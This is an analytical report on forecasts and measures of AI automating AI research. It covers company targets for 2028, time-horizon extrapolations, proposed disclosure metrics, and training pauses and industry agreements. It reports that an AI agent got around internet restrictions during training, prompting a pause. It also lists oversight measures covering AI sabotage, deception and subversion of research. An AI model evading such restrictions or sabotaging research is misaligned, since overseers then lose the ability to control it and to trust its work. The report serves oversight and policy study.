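OpenAI has the most precise date. In October 2025 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted AI at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and systems capable of more advanced research by March 2028, according to The Information. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) describes the later system as one that could handle whole research projects by itself. OpenAI says it met its 2026 goal, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company still aims to have a system that could set its own research questions by March 2028. That date is a company target rather than an estimate of probability.

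Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees at least a 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Cunningham and colleagues quote him as predicting a system that "could autonomously build its own successor". This second prediction could come true without the first, because a company might have such a system and still keep people in charge of the work.

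Daniel Kokotajlo forecasts the automation of coding alone. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He means the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A later update from AI Futures Project shortened the group's timelines slightly further.

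A pilot study that METR published in August 2025 comes closest to a forecast of the pace of progress. Experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) estimated how likely it was that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029. Cunningham and colleagues report a median answer of 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters. Effective compute has recently grown about ten-fold a year, so growth three times as fast would mean a thousand-fold a year. Anyone who gives that a 20% chance should give a lower chance to progress becoming ten times as fast. But the answers predate METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed, and the same people might give higher figures now.

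The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates for a much harder test, in which AI must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AI passes this test before 2100, the median expert forecast is 2050 and the median superforecaster forecast is 2047. These dates don't contradict OpenAI's, because AI could automate AI research long before it passed this test.

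| Event | Forecast | What it would mean for AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI researcher (OpenAI) | March 2028, as a target | Ten-fold effort or far more, depending on chips |
| AI able to build its successor alone (Clark) | 60% by the end of 2028 | Ten-fold effort or far more, depending on chips |
| Automated coder (Kokotajlo) | Even odds by mid-2028 | Probably less than ten-fold effort |
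| Effective compute growing three times as fast (METR's pilot study) | 8% to 20% by 2029 | Less than a ten-fold pace |
| AI better than most professionals at all mainly non-physical work (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2047 to 2050, if before 2100 | More than AI research requires |

### The trend behind the 2028 dates

Many of the early dates rest on time horizons. Chan and colleagues note that extrapolations of recent trends suggest AI will be able to do months-long research projects by mid-2028, though they call these extrapolations tentative. The calculation is short:

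horizon after t months = horizon now × 2^(t/d)

where d is the doubling time in months. Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks in early 2026. Horizons first doubled about every seven months. Chan and colleagues put the rate since 2024 at about three months, and Anthropic puts the recent rate at about four. The table starts from 12 hours in March 2026 and counts a working month as 167 hours.

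| Doubling time | When the horizon reaches one month | Horizon in June 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | February 2027 | About three years |
| 4 months | June 2027 | Almost eight months |
| 7 months | June 2028 | One month |

Even the old, slower trend reaches month-long tasks by mid-2028, but models would complete those tasks only half the time, and a company might not hand over a month's work at those odds. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) noted that the best model at the time succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of up to 1 hour and 10 minutes. If that length doubled every four months, models would reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks around mid-2028, about a year after reaching 50%.

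METR can no longer tell precisely whether the trend has continued. It estimates a model's horizon by giving it tasks that took people a known time and finding the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For this to work, the model has to fail enough of the long tasks. Claude Mythos Preview did so well that METR could say only that its horizon was "at least" 16 hours. METR considers higher estimates from its current tasks unreliable, and a few successes or failures could change them greatly. Better measurements need longer tasks, but timing a month-long task requires someone to work on it for a month.

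A single horizon also hides large differences between kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, such as making code run faster. The same models often fail at complex debugging, so a one-month horizon would not guarantee that AI could run a month-long research project.

### Can AI learn research judgement?

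Forecasters also disagree about whether AI can learn to choose research directions well. Anthropic argues that this ability may matter less than people think, because ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. AI already does much of that work. Even if Claude never learned good judgement, people could choose the directions while it did the rest.

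Anthropic also thinks AI may acquire judgement, as it has other skills it once lacked. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. But another copy of Claude decided which sessions had succeeded, and staff may have changed the tasks they gave Claude. Open-ended engineering is also easier to check than a choice between two research programmes, because the software eventually works or doesn't.

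Anthropic accepts that the trend could flatten, either because more compute and data might not produce good judgement or because the supply of chips and electricity might fall behind. Tom Cunningham and colleagues add that the economy may not grow fast enough to pay for ever larger investments in AI research. Cunningham and one of those colleagues, Parker Whitfill, wrote in a note for METR that the evidence for any of these limits is not overwhelming, and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

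### Signs of each level

Doubled software output would show up as twice as many releases as the growing workforce would have produced without AI, together with a similar rise in what people use or pay for. These would be better signs than the amount of code. Programmers recorded about one billion commits on GitHub in 2025. By mid-2026 they were recording 275 million a week, according to Anthropic, which is about 14 times the 2025 rate, but the available data show nothing like a 14-fold rise in useful software.

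Some software has no price, and much of it is used only inside the company that wrote it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that valued AI chatbots by asking people how much money they would accept to give them up. Economists could ask the same about other free programs. For in-house software, they could survey firms about the tools they built and the work those tools replaced.

If progress were ten times faster, software efficiency would double about every two weeks. One fast doubling would be weak evidence of this pace, since a new kind of model can produce a sudden jump. Five in a row would be much stronger evidence and would take under ten weeks. Outsiders might miss them, though, because they see only the models that companies release.

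The measurement would also have to hold computing power constant. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at one level of training compute and 26 times as efficient at a level thirty times higher. A company that simply trained larger models could therefore appear to have found better algorithms.

The most direct sign of a thousand-fold increase in effort would be the amount of inference compute that a company devotes to research, which no company publishes. A company with 5,000 human researchers would need five million AI ones. On Chan and colleagues' figures, that workforce would generate 2.5 trillion tokens a day, a quarter of what they think OpenAI could produce.

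Token counts alone could mislead, because a million agents might repeat the same failed experiment. Outsiders would also need to know who made the advances. A company could list the improvements in its latest model and record whether a person or an AI system proposed, tested and chose each one. If people still supplied half the important ideas, it would be hard to believe that AI provided 999 of every 1,000 units of research effort.

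### What companies could disclose

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and how well people oversee it. They also rate how feasible each measure would be to collect and how sensitive its results would be.

| Measure | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on tests of AI research | High | Low |
| Scores of people, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks | Moderate | Low to moderate |
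| Share of deliberate AI sabotage that oversight catches in tests | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Tests for deception and other misaligned behaviour | High | Low to moderate |
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for fixed performance | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | High | Low |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
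| How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Defects in AI's work, by level of human review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Division of compute between activities | Moderate to high | High |
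| Compute's share of research spending | High | Moderate |
| Actions that AI may take without approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

Companies can publish test scores and staff surveys most comfortably, but outsiders can learn little from these about how much research AI does. Data on how companies divide their compute would be more informative. Companies already track this closely, but rivals could learn a lot from it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore suggest that governments collect such figures in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Meanwhile, outsiders can estimate staff numbers and compute from public sources.

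Several of the measures are useful mainly in combination. A rise in compute's share of spending could mean that AI is replacing people or that the company has started a bigger training run. Knowing how the company divides its compute would help distinguish the two. Similarly, if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while reviewers found more defects in its work, outsiders would have good reason to worry about oversight.

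Most of these measures record automation only after it has happened, and they could miss the most important change. If AI did everything except set the direction of research, the measures would show almost complete automation, even though progress might have sped up very little. If AI then took over that last task, progress could speed up dramatically while the measures hardly changed. Companies might also understate automation to avoid regulation, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend that independent organisations check the results or collect some of the data themselves.

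Cunningham and colleagues ask for data that would help show whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration. They want companies to publish the training compute of recent models, the share of technical advances that AI produced, and how research spending divides between people, experiments and running AI researchers. The spending shares matter because they determine how fast total effort has grown:

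growth of effort = sum of (share of spending × growth) over all inputs

with growth rates in logarithms. Suppose that in one year a company's staff doubles, its experimental compute triples and its AI labour grows twenty-fold. If these inputs account for 30%, 60% and 10% of spending, effort grows 3.2-fold. If they account for 20%, 50% and 30%, it grows 4.9-fold. Should software efficiency triple in the same year, the returns to effort would be 0.94 in one case and 0.69 in the other. An outsider who knew every growth rate but not the spending shares could not tell which was right.

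Companies could also test whether more labour makes up for a shortage of chips, ideally by randomly varying how much labour and computing power each team gets. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead of human labour to make the experiment cheaper. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If they expected little from either alone but a lot from both, that would suggest that extra AI researchers would not help much without extra chips.

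Anthropic and OpenAI already publish some of this information, including figures on productivity, the use of agents and how often people have to step in. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* points out that neither company has said what values of these measures would make it limit automation.

### Pauses, agreements and opposition

Companies could also reach these levels later than forecast if they choose to pause training, as some did in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week halt to part of its training in August, after the break-in at Hugging Face, and a longer hold on its largest planned run, which restarted on 28 August. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

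OpenAI stopped again in September, weeks after repeating its March 2028 target. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company halted a training run after an agent got around internet restrictions, and said it would pause all other training and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

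At ten times today's pace, a company that paused for two weeks would forgo as much progress as now takes twenty weeks, so a company with close rivals would find it harder to stop.

Some AI companies' leaders want to slow down together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to match that. Evaluators could give outsiders better information, but their presence alone doesn't slow progress.

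The same is true of the accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. President Trump also signed it and has vowed never to "stifle" AI. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has suggested that the industry as a whole doesn't need to slow down, although Meta delayed one of its models over safety concerns.

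Anthropic argues that if it stopped alone, less careful companies would catch up. It expects it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers did too and everyone could verify it. Verification would be difficult, because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. The parties would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Countries have built such systems for weapons, but it took them decades.

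Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare the tools in advance. A government could limit how fast AI capabilities may increase, or require independent tests before a company uses a new model internally. It could also arrange with data centres to pause particular research in an emergency. Chan and colleagues warn that officials could abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one.

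These measures would affect the three levels differently. If today's tools are good enough to double software output, a halt to training new models would do little to stop that, because people would keep learning to use the tools. But it would directly delay a ten-fold increase in AI research effort. Restrictions on what AI agents may do inside a company would hold back research effort most, since the agents could not work as researchers even if chips were available to run them.

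Local opposition to data centres works more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues cite a tally of $85 billion in American projects cancelled over three years. These cancellations don't remove existing chips, but they could leave companies with fewer chips for experiments just as AI researchers begin to propose far more experiments.
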